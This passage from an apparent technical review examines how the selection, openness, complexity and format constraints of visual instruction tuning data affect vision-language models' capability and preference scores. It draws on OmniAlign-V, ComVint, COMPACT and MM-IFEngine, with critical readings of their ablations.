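Higher complexity accounts for about half of the overall gain but does not improve the LLaVA-in-the-Wild score, which drops by 4 points. A drop would be expected when concise answers replace some of the long ones, but this one may be noise, since two random samples from the same mixture differed by 6 points (70.5 for a sample of 49,000 and 64.3 for one of 65,000). In another ablation, questions that combined one to three skills did better on LLaVA-in-the-Wild than questions limited to one. The results show a benefit for capability and no clear effect on preference.

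### Selecting varied samples

Data-selection studies measure the value of variety differently, by training on a small part of an existing dataset. Hong and colleagues chose 25% of the LLaVA-1.5 mixture in several ways. To select for diversity alone, they used farthest point sampling, which repeatedly adds the sample least like those already chosen. Their quality score, data intrinsic consistency, measures how well the image, instruction and answer fit together.

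| Selection method | Performance relative to full data |
|---|---|
| Random | 96.7% |
| Diversity only | 97.0% |
| Consistency only | 100.4% |
| Consistency and diversity | 101.4% |

Selecting for diversity alone was barely better than selecting at random, perhaps because a random quarter of a large dataset is already varied. Selecting unusual samples also tends to pick out faulty ones.

But ignoring diversity can do harm, as Sun and colleagues found when selecting 10% of Vision-Flan. Their method includes a "preference" score, which estimates how much the model's loss on a sample falls after a single training step, not what people like. Selecting by this score alone gave 92.3% of full-data performance, compared with 95.3% for random selection, because the chosen samples were too alike. Adding a quality score helped little (93.3%), while adding diversity instead raised performance to 99.3%.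 Quality and diversity without the preference score reached 100.2%, and all three together reached 102.6%. Differences of a point or two mean little here, since random selection did worse with 15% of the data (93.8%) than with 10%.

Neither of these two studies measured human preference, either directly or through a judge model. Sun and colleagues used only capability benchmarks. Hong and colleagues included one open-ended test, MM-Vet, but it grades correctness. *Vision-Flan*, *TaskGalaxy* and *Visual Compositional Tuning* came closer, but all three relied on LLaVA-Bench, and none of the five studies collected human votes or reported win rates.

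A selection method could therefore change how a model writes without any effect on its reported score. One half of Hong and colleagues' consistency score shows how this might happen. It compares the average loss per token on the answer $y$ with and without the image $I$, given the instruction $x$:

$$\text{VIC} = \exp\left(\mathcal{L}_w(y \mid x) - \mathcal{L}_w(y \mid x, I)\right)$$

The subscript $w$ indicates that words such as prepositions carry less weight. If seeing the picture of the man's shirt raises the probability of "yellow" from 0.1 to 0.9, the one-word answer "Yellow" scores 9. In "The man is wearing a yellow shirt", only one of four content words depends on the colour. If the image does not help predict the other three and the remaining words have no weight, the score is $9^{1/4}$, about 1.7. The short answer scores higher, although both contain the same fact. The other half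 of the score probably favours full sentences, since it rewards answers from which the model can reconstruct the question, and a full sentence reveals more of it. The final score is the lower of the two, so the effect on answer length is hard to predict without measuring it.

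## Open-ended questions and images that support them

The same kind of infographic can support very different training questions. InfographicVQA, an academic question set, includes "What is the respiratory disease death rate for individuals aged 70+?", which requires reading one number. The corresponding question in OmniAlign-V, Zhao and colleagues' dataset, is how that death rate compares with those of other age groups and what the comparison might suggest.

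The InfographicVQA question is closed because every correct answer gives the same number. The OmniAlign-V question is open-ended because it has many acceptable answers that differ in quality. A weak answer could mention only that older people die more often, while a better one could give the rates and offer a likely reason. The open-ended question also includes the closed one, since comparing the rates requires reading them.

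Open-ended questions are rarer in a typical mixture than the number of samples suggests. About a quarter of the samples in the LLaVA-1.5 mixture consist of open-ended questions, but many of the other samples contain several short questions each. *Bridging Writing Manner Gap in Visual Instruction Tuning by Creating LLM-aligned Instructions* (2025) counts 361,000 open-ended question-answer rounds, and Wu and colleagues count 3.44 million rounds in the whole mixture. Open-ended rounds therefore make up about a tenth of the total, and some of these are simple questions that GPT-4 happened to answer in a full sentence.

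### How Zhao and colleagues generated open questions

Zhao and colleagues sorted their images into natural ones, mostly photographs, and infographic ones, designed to convey information. They paired the natural images with knowledge questions, inference questions or creative tasks. The infographic images were art, charts, diagrams and posters, and each type had its own prompt or source.

The natural images came from three existing collections (CC-3M, Flickr30k and GQA) and were filtered in two steps. The first used IC9600, a model that scores visual complexity, to remove images with few objects or a plain background. A complex image can still offer little to discuss (the paper's example is a picture filled with tents), so the second step used another model, Recognize Anything, to identify the objects in the remaining images and discarded images with little meaningful content.

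These filters do not suit infographics, which convey information through text, colours, lines and symbols. For this group, Zhao and colleagues chose sources that were already rich in detail. They took textbook diagrams, posters from InfographicVQA, charts from ChartQA (excluding those with only two columns), and 2,000 paintings spread evenly across styles.

GPT-4o needed only one prompt with a few examples to write varied knowledge questions, and another to write inference questions. The knowledge prompt suggests asking for a recipe for the food in a picture, the history of a landmark or the characteristics of a dog's breed. The inference prompt requires reasoning beyond what is directly visible but rules out speculation and words such as "maybe". Some inference questions may therefore be barely open-ended. For example, the prompt lists "Is there anything else on the table other than the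 pizza?" as a good question.

Several prompts also forbid questions that reveal what the image shows. The chart prompt rejects a question about why private health spending is so much higher in Argentina than in Fiji and Benin. The corrected version asks whether spending differs between the three countries and, if so, what might explain it. A model must then read the chart before it can explain any difference.

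Creative questions needed more steps, because a single prompt produced too little variety. Zhao and colleagues wrote a set of seed questions $\mathcal{Q}_s$, each for a different creative task. For each image, a small vision-language model wrote a detailed caption $C$, and a language model $\mathcal{M}$ used the caption to select a much smaller set of suitable seeds:

$$\mathcal{Q}'_s = \mathcal{M}(C, \mathcal{Q}_s), \qquad |\mathcal{Q}'_s| \ll |\mathcal{Q}_s|$$

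The pipeline then drew three question types at random from $\mathcal{Q}'_s$ and gave them to GPT-4o as examples. The selection keeps the questions relevant to the image, and the random draw makes it less likely that similar images all get the same question.

The finished dataset has about 205,000 samples. They include 39,000 knowledge questions, 37,000 inference questions, 10,000 creative ones, 44,000 about infographics (over half of them posters) and 35,000 about image details. Another 38,000 "instruction-following" samples are knowledge questions with an added requirement and an answer revised to meet it.

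### Results with the new questions

Zhao and colleagues trained each of three models twice, once on LLaVA-Next-778K and once on a mixture of its image samples and OmniAlign-V. The numbers for MM-AlignBench and WildVision-Bench are win rates.

| Model | MM-AlignBench | WildVision-Bench | MIA-Bench | MM-Vet | MMMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, InternLM2.5-7B | 3.6 → 50.0 | 18.4 → 28.2 | 75.4 → 85.4 | 41.2 → 43.5 | 42.6 → 43.3 |
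| LLaVA-NeXT, InternLM2.5-7B | 20.6 → 57.1 | 23.4 → 29.6 | 76.9 → 86.7 | 41.8 → 47.7 | 44.1 → 46.8 |
| LLaVA-NeXT, Qwen2.5-32B | 26.6 → 62.3 | 25.2 → 40.2 | 86.0 → 89.6 | 47.7 → 56.9 | 55.2 → 60.7 |

All 15 scores rose. The larger model's 15-point gain on WildVision-Bench is especially useful evidence because that benchmark's questions come from users of a voting site. The gain is about five standard errors, so the choice of test questions is very unlikely to explain it. The open-ended data also did not visibly harm recognition skills, since the changes in MMBench scores ranged from −0.2 to +1.3 points.

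OmniAlign-V as a whole improved preference scores, but it is unclear how much of the gain came from asking open questions, because the new mixture is also larger and differs in its images, teacher and answer length.

### Which questions helped

To find out which parts of the dataset mattered, Zhao and colleagues added them one after another to the training data for LLaVA-NeXT with InternLM2.5-7B. Dividing each gain on MM-AlignBench by the number of samples added gives a rough measure of efficiency. The 95% intervals in the table reflect only the sampling error from using 252 test questions, and their calculation assumes that the verdicts on successive models are independent.

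| Samples added | Number | MM-AlignBench | Gain per 10,000 | 95% interval | WildVision-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.6 | | | 23.4 |
| Knowledge, inference and detail | 111,000 | 23.4 | 0.25 | −0.4 to 0.9 | 23.2 |
| Instruction-following | 38,000 | 36.5 | 3.4 | 1.4 to 5.5 | 26.2 |
| Creative | 10,000 | 43.7 | 7.2 | −1.3 to 15.7 | 26.6 |
| Infographic | 44,000 | 57.1 | 3.0 | 1.1 to 5.0 | 29.6 |

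Creative questions appear to be the most efficient, but their interval is so wide that they could be more or less efficient than the instruction-following and infographic samples. The reward score rose by 12.3 points when the creative samples were added, which makes chance a less likely explanation for their effect. That rise is a little over two standard errors if the verdicts are spread like those for InternVL2-8B.

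The low value for knowledge, inference and detail questions seems more reliable. It is also surprising, since nearly all the instruction-following samples are knowledge questions with an extra requirement. One explanation is that the extra requirements are useful because they teach a model to vary its answers to suit the request.

The order in which the groups were added may also have mattered. The 111,000 samples made up only about 13% of the mixture when they were added, so short answers may still have determined the model's default style. The next 38,000 could have had a large effect simply because they further raised the share of fuller answers. Adding the same groups in a different order might have given a different ranking.

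A smaller experiment supports this explanation. Zhao and colleagues trained the same architecture on a random 77,000 samples from LLaVA-Next-778K, then added 33,000 knowledge and inference questions. The win rate on MM-AlignBench rose from 15.1% to 35.3%, a gain of 6.1 points per 10,000 samples, about 24 times the value in the table. The model trained on a mixture about eight times as large, with 111,000 such questions, reached only 23.4%. The smaller experiment left out the questions about image details, which may account for some of the difference, but the difference is large enough to show that the gain per sample depends heavily on the rest of the mixture.

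Differences between runs also add uncertainty. In the paper's table on preference training, what appears to be the same LLaVA-NeXT baseline has a win rate of 9.5% on MM-AlignBench, not 20.6%. That 11-point gap is larger than the gain from the creative questions and nearly as large as the gains from the instruction-following and infographic samples. Each intermediate score also affects two steps of the ablation, so if the model with creative data scored high by chance, the ablation would overstate the benefit of the creative samples and understate that of the infographic samples.

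MM-AlignBench resembles the OmniAlign-V training data in its images as well as in its GPT-4o-written questions. Some of its images come from CC-3M's test set, ChartQA and InfographicVQA, all of which have counterparts in OmniAlign-V, and Zhao and colleagues chose the natural images in both with the same filters. Training on similar images and questions could explain much of the gain from infographics, although the infographics also raised scores on WildVision-Bench by 3.0 points and on MM-Vet by 3.3.

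Creative questions helped only on MM-AlignBench. On WildVision-Bench, the win rate rose by 0.4 points but the reward fell by 0.2, and the MM-Vet score fell by 0.2. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the other two tests lacking creative requests about images. If they are right, creative samples teach a model to handle creative requests and do little for its other answers. Their value then depends on how often users make such requests. Voters on Chatbot Arena made enough of them for *VisionArena* to analyse creative writing as a separate category.

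### Choosing images with more to discuss

The experiment with 77,000 samples also tested the image filters. Zhao and colleagues generated 33,000 knowledge and inference questions from filtered CC-3M images and the same number from unfiltered ones. The two sets had the same size, teacher and question types, so this is the best-controlled comparison in the paper.

| Training data | MM-AlignBench | WildVision-Bench | MM-Vet |
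|---|---|---|---|
| 77,000 original samples | 15.1 | 13.6 | 37.7 |
| The same plus 33,000, unfiltered images | 31.4 | 22.0 | 42.0 |
| The same plus 33,000, filtered images | 35.3 | 22.6 | 44.4 |

Filtering improved all three scores, but by much less than adding the questions did. The 3.9-point gain on MM-AlignBench is slightly less than one standard error, and that benchmark's own natural images passed through the same filters. On WildVision-Bench, filtering raised the win rate by 0.6 points and the reward by 4.8.

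The MM-AlignBench rewards in this experiment are puzzling. The filtered version has a reward of −41.0 and a win rate of 35.3%, while a model in the subset ablation has a reward of −17.3 and a win rate of 36.5%. A reward as low as −41.0 would require "much worse" verdicts on at least four fifths of the questions the filtered version didn't win. That is possible, but no model with a similar win rate in the paper's main ranking comes close to this proportion.

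Detailed images plausibly help, because a photograph of one object on a plain background gives a teacher little to ask about. The results fit this idea but are too weak to establish it. They also cannot separate the effect of the images from that of the questions, since GPT-4o probably wrote better questions about the more detailed images.

### Complexity compared with diversity

A question can be difficult without being open-ended. Du, Guo and colleagues (2023) studied difficulty in *What Makes for Good Visual Instructions?* and concluded that complex questions improve a model more than diverse ones. They fine-tuned BLIP-2 and MiniGPT-4, a similar model built on Vicuna, on six datasets. Three were the parts of LLaVA-Instruct, and the other three represented diversity (LRV), spatial detail (Shikra-RD) and complexity (A-OKVQA, whose questions need outside knowledge).

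The tests were MME and SEED-Bench, a set of questions on image understanding. The average in the table covers SEED-Bench and the two halves of MME, perception and cognition.

| Training data | Samples | MiniGPT-4, SEED-Bench | MiniGPT-4, average | BLIP-2, SEED-Bench | BLIP-2, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further tuning | 0 | 43.3 | 27.0 | 53.7 | 36.8 |
| LLaVA captions | 23,000 | 41.6 | 17.8 | 52.3 | 30.7 |
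| LLaVA conversations | 256,000 | 46.0 | 21.4 | 51.0 | 32.5 |
| LLaVA reasoning | 77,000 | 43.7 | 33.5 | 50.9 | 38.4 |
| LRV | 150,000 | 50.9 | 18.3 | 54.6 | 23.6 |
| Shikra-RD | 4,000 | 41.8 | 17.2 | 52.9 | 35.0 |
| A-OKVQA | not reported | 44.0 | 34.1 | 52.6 | 41.4 |

A-OKVQA has the best average for both models, but LRV, the diverse dataset, came first on SEED-Bench with both. Du and colleagues' table therefore contradicts their statement that A-OKVQA had the highest accuracy on all benchmarks.

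LRV's poor average comes from MME, where its low scores may reflect trouble with answering yes or no more than a lack of understanding. MME asks two questions about each picture, one whose answer is yes and one whose answer is no, and Du and colleagues count a picture only if the model gets both right. Random guessing would succeed on 25% of pictures. After training on LRV, MiniGPT-4 scored 3.1% on the perception half and BLIP-2 scored 10.9%. Results so far below chance suggest that the models gave the same answer to both questions or replied in a form the scoring could not parse.

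MiniGPT-4 also scored well below chance on MME perception after training on three other datasets (8.3% to 12.9%), and only LLaVA's reasoning questions and A-OKVQA kept it above chance. Much of the apparent advantage of complexity could therefore be in answering yes/no questions. In a further comparison with LLaVA, LRV scored higher than A-OKVQA on SEED-Bench (56.6 to 54.0) and slightly higher on MME perception, but lower on MME cognition. Three authors also checked 100 samples from each of three datasets and judged 65% of LRV's answers correct, compared with 86% for LLaVA's reasoning questions.

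The comparison within LLaVA-Instruct is better evidence that complexity matters, because the conversations and the reasoning questions share a teacher and a method. The reasoning set is less than a third as large, but it gave higher average scores with both models, by 12.1 points for MiniGPT-4 and 5.9 for BLIP-2. However, the answers also differ in length, and the SEED-Bench results do not favour the reasoning set.

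### Making questions more complex

Du and colleagues then built ComVint, a dataset of 32,000 complex questions. About 12,000 of them require matching people and objects in the text to those in the image. The images for these questions come from Flickr30k, and the researchers favoured ones with long captions because GPT-4 wrote the questions from captions and object positions. The other 20,000 questions need outside knowledge. For these, the researchers gave GPT-4 the object in each image whose name is rarest in the collection, which steers it towards less common knowledge.

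GPT-4 then rewrote the questions to make them harder, usually once or twice. The prompt called for more steps of reasoning or knowledge but allowed only 10 to 20 extra words. ChatGPT removed questions that contradicted the captions, then converted some of the open-ended questions into yes/no or multiple-choice form, so not all questions in the finished dataset are open-ended.

In one example, the question is whether a woman is copying another artist's work. To answer, a model has to compare her canvas with a picture on the wall behind it, but the answer is just yes and a short reason. The question requires several steps of reasoning but leaves little room for answers to differ in quality.

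Du and colleagues measured complexity as the average number of reasoning steps per question. They sampled 1,000 questions from each dataset, had GPT-3.5 break each one into sub-questions, and counted each sub-question as a step. They plotted this average against the test results of four models. Accuracy rises roughly in a straight line as complexity increases. LRV doesn't fit the trend, which they attribute to its incorrect answers. The trend is weak evidence that complexity causes the improvement, because there are only seven datasets and they also differ in size, format and accuracy.

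An ablation with LLaVA gives more direct evidence. Training on ComVint raised the model's average on SEED-Bench and MME from 33.7 to 45.5. Training on a basic version of the dataset, made without the rewriting or the demand for complexity in the original prompts, raised it only to 36.1. Most of ComVint's benefit on these tests therefore depended on the steps that made it complex. Errors or a difference in quantity could also have contributed, because skipping the rewriting may have skipped the check that followed it, and the paper does not give the size of the basic version.

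All these tests are closed-ended. They show that complex questions can improve capability, but no person or judge compared the models' answers for helpfulness or style.

The rewriting method comes from *WizardLM* (2023), which applied it to text-only instructions. The rewritten instructions covered more varied topics than human-written ones from ShareGPT, and ChatGPT rated the rewritten ones as more complex.

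*MMEvol* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) adapted the method to images and changed even more properties of the data at once. Three rounds of rewriting turned 163,000 questions into 447,000 that cover less obvious objects, need more reasoning and take more varied forms. For example, a question about the number of people became one about the number and colours of the flags in the distance. Training on the rewritten data instead of the original questions raised the average score over 13 tests by 3.1 points. The filter used to select rewrites counted longer question-answer pairs as more complex, so the gain could also come from length.

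### Hard questions with one-word answers

Wu and colleagues' COMPACT questions come closest to changing difficulty without changing openness, because the prompt requires answers to be a single word or short phrase. The prompt also lists "What might the person be thinking?" as a bad question because it is subjective. The answers average 1.7 tokens, compared with 21.7 in a LLaVA-1.5 sample of the same size.

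In one experiment, Wu and colleagues kept the images and the number of samples fixed and changed only how many skills each question combined. Training on a mixture of questions that combined one, two or three skills gave better average results than training only on questions that combined three. Wu and colleagues suggest that a model needs simple questions to learn each skill separately.

The mixture helped mostly on test questions that need three or four skills. On MMStar, a multiple-choice test, accuracy was 0.5% lower than with training on single-skill questions when a test question needed one skill, but 3.6% higher when it needed two, 22.7% higher for three and 33.5% higher for four. However, COMPACT's score on open-ended requests did not rise with complexity.

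The two definitions of complexity also rank image descriptions differently. Wu and colleagues put a request to describe a photo in detail at the top of their scale, because a full description can involve all ten skills. Du and colleagues consider LLaVA's caption data the least complex, because describing a picture takes few steps of reasoning. The claim that complexity helps can therefore support including either more descriptions or fewer.

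Research on text-only models also warns against simply choosing the hardest data. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, estimated difficulty from the results of thousands of language models on six datasets, using item response theory, a method from educational testing. In its simplest form, the chance that model $m$ answers question $i$ correctly is

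$$P(\text{correct}) = \sigma(\theta_m - b_i)$$

where $\theta_m$ is the model's ability and $b_i$ the question's difficulty. This measures what models actually find hard, not how many steps a question seems to need. Training on only easy or only hard questions did not bring consistent improvements across the whole range, which agrees with the advantage of mixed questions in COMPACT.

*Data Difficulty and the Generalization--Extrapolation Tradeoff in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) finds that the best difficulty for training data depends on how much data there is. If this also holds for images, Du and colleagues' ranking of datasets, which range from 4,000 to 256,000 samples, may not hold if the datasets are all the same size.

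Small models may gain the least from hard questions. *Limits of Difficulty Scaling* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a language model with 1.5 billion parameters on maths problems. The model solved more problems at the second-highest of five difficulty levels when trained on only the three easiest levels (29.0%) than when trained on all five. A 3-billion-parameter model also did better at that level with the easier training set, but it solved fewer of the easiest problems (70.9% against 75.8%). These studies measure correct answers, and none of them shows how difficulty affects the quality of open-ended writing.

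### Testing openness on its own

To test the effect of openness directly, researchers could train the same model on the same images, once with closed questions and once with open ones. This would be fairly easy with OmniAlign-V, because its posters and charts come from datasets that already contain closed questions. Zhao and colleagues report no such run, and answer length would still confound the comparison. Other work has tested parts of the idea.

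*Omni-Thinker* (2025) compares two text-only models trained through reinforcement learning on the same multiple-choice questions. The only difference was that one had to end with the full text of the answer and the other with only its letter. When the questions later came without options, the full-text model got 51% right and the letter model 41%. The letter model was slightly better when options were available. Practice at writing out answers therefore carried over to questions without options, but each of these questions still had one correct answer, and style did not count.

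Training on closed-ended questions can also improve open-ended answers. In *VLMs Need Words* (2026), Qwen3VL-2B learned to match squiggles in multiple-choice questions. Afterwards it was better at describing, in its own words, the differences between two pictures of simple 3D shapes, and its descriptions received an average grade of 5.1 out of 10. Neither the pictures nor the answer format resembled the training task. The judge compared each description with a list of the true differences, so the grade measures accuracy rather than writing quality.

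Some evidence also suggests why open questions might teach a model more about an image. *Tinted Frames* (2026) compares vision-language models' processing of the same question in open, yes/no and multiple-choice form, and finds that they direct more attention to the relevant part of the image when the question is open. This held for Qwen2.5VL-7B and four other models, although with Gemma 3, yes/no questions sometimes drew more attention to the image overall. If the pattern also occurs during training, closed questions would give a model less practice at using the relevant part of an image. However, the experiment tested models that were already trained, so it cannot show that training on open questions produces better ones.

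Too many detailed answers, however, can lead a model to reply in detail whatever the user asks. *VisCon-100K* (2025), which introduces a dataset built from web images and their surrounding text, adds free-form and multiple-choice questions to the dataset's long captions. It reports that the question-answer pairs reduce this tendency, and that this becomes more important as the dataset grows.

The ComVint experiments had similar results. When Du and colleagues left all 32,000 questions open-ended, LLaVA averaged 39.5 on closed tests, compared with 45.5 when they converted some of the questions to yes/no and multiple choice. They also trained InstructBLIP on LLaVA's long reasoning answers alone, and its score on OK-VQA, a test with short answers, fell from 57.8 to 46.5. Training on ComVint, which mixes formats, raised the score to 58.7.

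## The length, format and accuracy of the answers

Users often specify the format of an answer, and a model can answer correctly without following it. Shiono, Miyawaki and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models*, asked several models to classify a film review and output only "positive" or "negative". The language model Llama 2-Chat answered "positive". A vision-language model built on it and trained on LLaVA-Instruct answered "The sentiment of the movie review is positive". This classification is correct, but a program expecting a single word could not use the answer.

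Zhao and colleagues list "diverse response formats", varying in length and style, among the properties that a dataset for preference alignment should have. This could mean that the answers are longer on average, that their lengths and formats vary more, or that the form of each answer fits its request. Longer answers can raise a win rate simply because voters and judges tend to like them. More varied answers give the model more forms to choose from, but it learns which one to choose only if the forms in the training data fit the requests.

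### Measuring the spread of answer lengths

Zhao and colleagues plotted the answer lengths in OmniAlign-V beside those in two other synthetic datasets, ShareGPT4V and ALLaVA. ShareGPT4V consists of captions written by a vision-language model, and ALLaVA contains complex questions and answers. They describe OmniAlign-V's distribution as "more balanced" but do not define balance or quantify it. They also did not train a model on either of the other datasets in place of OmniAlign-V, so it is unclear whether the difference affects how well a model matches human preferences.

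The usual measure of spread, the standard deviation, would not capture balance. Take a mixture with three 3-token answers for every 150-token answer. Its standard deviation is

$$147 \cdot \sqrt{0.75 \cdot 0.25} \approx 64 \text{ tokens}$$

If the lengths were instead spread evenly between 3 and 150 tokens, the standard deviation would be only $147/\sqrt{12} \approx 42$. The first mixture has a larger standard deviation but no medium-length answers, so it would give a model no examples of answers two or three sentences long. A dataset of medium-length answers could therefore be useful even if adding it lowered the mixture's standard deviation.

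The fit between answers and requests needs a separate measure. If $L$ is the length of an answer and $x$ is the request, including the image, the variance of $L$ splits into two parts:

$$\text{Var}(L) = \text{Var}\left(\mathbb{E}[L \mid x]\right) + \mathbb{E}\left[\text{Var}(L \mid x)\right]$$

Some of the variation in answer length can be predicted from the request, and the rest remains among answers to the same request. Suppose that half the answers in a dataset are short and half are long. If nothing in the requests hints at the length, they predict none of the variation, and the model can only learn how common each length is. If every request specifies a length, almost all of the variation is predictable, and the model can learn which length to use. The answers are the same in both cases, so their average length and spread are also the same.

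### A sentence that asks for a short answer

LLaVA-1.5's developers added a request for "a single word or phrase" to the academic questions in its training data. This made the length of the answers predictable without changing the answers.

The model also learns from questions that lack a sentence specifying the answer format. In the LLaVA-1.5 mixture, many of these questions come from conversations written by GPT-4, which answered in full sentences. A user's plain question resembles those conversations and tends to get a conversational reply, while a benchmark question that ends with the format sentence gets a single word.

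This solution covers only a few fixed requests, but a user might want three bullet points, or a reply under 50 words that avoids a certain term. LLaVA-NeXT-7B was trained on a revised version of the mixture. *MM-IFEngine* (Ding, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that it scored only 37.7% on IFEval, the text-only test of checkable instructions. The paper does not report a score for the underlying language model, so it is unclear how much of this weakness came from visual instruction tuning.

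### Training with and without format instructions

Shiono and colleagues tested whether stating the output format during training preserves a language model's ability to follow instructions. They took 5,000 photographs from the COCO collection, had GPT-4V caption them, and drew 100 format instructions from IFEval. For each caption and instruction, GPT-4 wrote a question and an answer in the required format, then a second answer without regard to the format.

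This gave them four datasets of 5,000 samples each.

| Dataset | Input | Format instruction | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| FOVIT | Image and question | Yes | In the required format |
| NoFOVIT | Image and question | No | Ordinary |
| FOIT | Caption and question | Yes | In the required format |
| NoFOIT | Caption and question | No | Ordinary |

The researchers checked 100 FOVIT samples by hand. The question and answer were consistent with the image in 95 of them, and the answer followed the format instruction in 83. In one failure, the answer did not repeat the word "story" as often as required. A model that reproduced this failure rate would fail to follow about one format instruction in six. However, a model that always picked the most probable continuation could learn to follow instructions more reliably than the answers in its training data do.

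The vision-language models used the LLaVA-1.5 architecture, with either Llama 2-Chat 7B or Llama 3.1 8B Instruct as the language model. Shiono and colleagues trained the connector and the language model for one pass over FOVIT, NoFOVIT or LLaVA-Instruct, which contains no explicit format instructions. They trained the language models alone on the two caption datasets.

The test consisted of nine text classification tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a review or whether two questions mean the same thing. Each prompt told the model which label to output for each class, and some labels were more natural than others.

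| Labels | Output for a positive review | Output for a negative review | Test items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | positive | negative | 22,290 |
| Neutral | foo | bar | 44,580 |
| Unnatural | negative | positive | 22,290 |

A model that ignores the instruction and relies on habit can still do well with natural labels, but it will fail with unnatural ones.

The main score was $F_1$, which combines precision (the share of the answer's words that belong to the correct label) and recall (the share of the label's words that appear in the answer). If the label is one word and the answer contains it along with $k$ other words, then

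$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \frac{1}{k+1} \cdot 1}{\frac{1}{k+1} + 1} = \frac{2}{k+2}$$

The answer "positive" scores 1, but "The sentiment of the movie review is positive" scores only 0.29 because it has five extra words (the scoring ignores "the"). To score 1, a model must therefore give only the right label.

With Llama 2-Chat, every tuned model had a lower $F_1$ than the original language model, except the one trained on FOIT. Training on LLaVA-Instruct lowered it markedly. The model trained on FOVIT consistently beat the one trained on NoFOVIT, and FOIT likewise beat NoFOIT. Format instructions thus limited the decline, with or without images, but did not always prevent it. Shiono's earlier poster, *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Vision-Language Models (LVLMs)*, also reports a decline for Llama 2-Chat, with all the vision-language models doing worse than the language model on unnatural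 labels.

In a more practical experiment, Shiono and colleagues added FOVIT to LLaVA-Instruct, with FOVIT making up about 3% of the mixture. The average $F_1$ rose with both language models. The table gives recall on the same test and grades on LLaVA-Bench.

| Language model | Training data | Recall | LLaVA-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-Chat 7B | LLaVA-Instruct | 49.9 | 50.4 |
| Llama 2-Chat 7B | LLaVA-Instruct and FOVIT | 59.8 | 49.4 |
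| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | LLaVA-Instruct | 66.9 | 45.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | LLaVA-Instruct and FOVIT | 67.4 | 49.0 |

Extra words do not affect recall, so the two scores together show what the model learned. With Llama 3.1, recall barely changed, which means the model gained almost entirely by leaving out unnecessary words. With Llama 2-Chat, recall rose by about 10 points, so the model must also have chosen the right label more often.

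Shiono and colleagues describe the recall of the models trained only on LLaVA-Instruct as high, and conclude that these models gave the right label in the wrong format. That conclusion is doubtful for Llama 2-Chat, whose recall of 49.9% is about what a model would get by naming one of the two possible labels at random.

Only the study's LLaVA-Bench grades relate to preference. On this 60-question test, one grade fell by 1.0 point and the other rose by 3.6. The format data did no detectable harm, but it did not clearly make the answers more popular. Any benefit might appear only when the question specifies a format, as it does in the classification test but often does not in ordinary use.

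The classification test also contains no images, so it does not show whether FOVIT helps a model follow format instructions when describing a picture. Every correct answer is a bare label, so a model that had only learned to give shorter answers would also score higher. Shiono and colleagues do not report the average answer lengths in FOVIT and NoFOVIT. If the FOVIT answers were shorter, part of FOVIT's advantage could come from brevity.

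### Constraints added to ordinary questions

OmniAlign-V applies a similar idea to longer answers in its 38,000 instruction-following samples. Zhao and colleagues started with finished knowledge questions and answers. A language model selected a type of instruction that suited each question and did not depend on what the image showed. The pipeline then worked the instruction into the question, and a language model revised the answer to follow it while staying consistent with the original. Much of the content can therefore stay the same, so the sample mainly adds practice in adjusting the form. In the subset ablation, adding these samples raised the win rate on MM-AlignBench by 13 points.

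Other parts of OmniAlign-V vary the form of the answers less deliberately. The prompt for inference questions specified a "clear and concise" answer, while GPT-4o wrote comprehensive, formatted answers to knowledge questions. But Zhao and colleagues found that many of the inference answers did not explain enough, so they had a language model add reasoning and background information. This probably made the answers more helpful, but it also made them longer and removed some of the dataset's variety.

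In *MM-IFEngine*, Ding and colleagues built a larger set of constraints. Their pipeline selects detailed images and gives each a task, such as writing a caption for social media. It then adds constraints from 32 types in six groups, which cover length, mathematics, language and formatting, rhetoric and logic, actions, and keywords. According to the paper's supplement, the length constraints can limit the number of paragraphs, sentences or words, or restrict the answer to yes or no. In one example, the question is what the chefs in a picture are doing. The answer must have 20 to 30 words, capitalise only the first letter of each sentence, and mention neither the chefs' gender nor any specific utensil.

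Random combinations of constraints can contradict each other or the task, so a language model checked each set for conflicts. InternVL2.5-78B, a large open model, then wrote the answers. It could not satisfy every constraint. Ding and colleagues kept only answers with at least 80% compliance. The finished dataset has 23,000 samples with 3 to 12 constraints each.

They also turned the data into preference pairs for DPO. The preferred answer follows the constraints, and the rejected one is Qwen2-VL-7B's answer to the same question with some or all of the constraints removed. In the table, "written" refers to 300 questions that constrain the text of the answer, and "perception" to 100 questions that depend on details of the image. Both are parts of MM-IFEval, the group's own benchmark. MIA-Bench, by Qian, Ye and colleagues (2025), has 400 prompts.

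| Model | Further training | MM-IFEval, written | MM-IFEval, perception | MIA-Bench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-Llama3-8B | None | 45.9 | 21.0 | 83.3 | 50.7 |
| | Instruction tuning | 59.3 | 19.0 | 86.5 | 56.3 |
| | DPO | 58.7 | 21.0 | 90.0 | 69.1 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | None | 42.7 | 40.0 | 80.5 | 47.4 |
| | Instruction tuning | 57.0 | 38.0 | 87.7 | 52.6 |
| | DPO | 55.2 | 43.0 | 88.1 | 59.7 |

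Both methods taught the models to follow written constraints, and the skill carried over to IFEval, which has no images. Perception was tested with 100 questions, such as listing the letters still visible on a poster when its right half is covered. Those scores changed by at most 3 points, well within the sampling error. The training data evidently improved the form of the answers but not how well the models read images.

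Instruction tuning also lowered Qwen2-VL-7B's average across eight other benchmarks from 72.3 to 70.7, and its score for reading text in images from 86.7 to 81.8. LLaVA-NeXT's average rose slightly, from 58.9 to 59.3. After DPO, neither average changed by more than 0.2 points, which Ding and colleagues attribute to the part of DPO that keeps the model close to its starting point.

The gains from DPO may owe as much to the quality of the preferred answers as to the constraints. Ding and colleagues also tried rejected answers that Qwen2-VL-7B generated with all the constraints but without the image. Training on these pairs still produced about two thirds of the improvement on the three instruction-following tests (6.8 of 10.1 points for Qwen2-VL-7B, and 7.3 of 11.6 for LLaVA-NeXT). The preferred answers came from a model about ten times as large, so the pairs also contrast a stronger model's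 answers with a weaker one's. However, the smaller model often breaks constraints even when it receives them, so these pairs still provide some training in following constraints.

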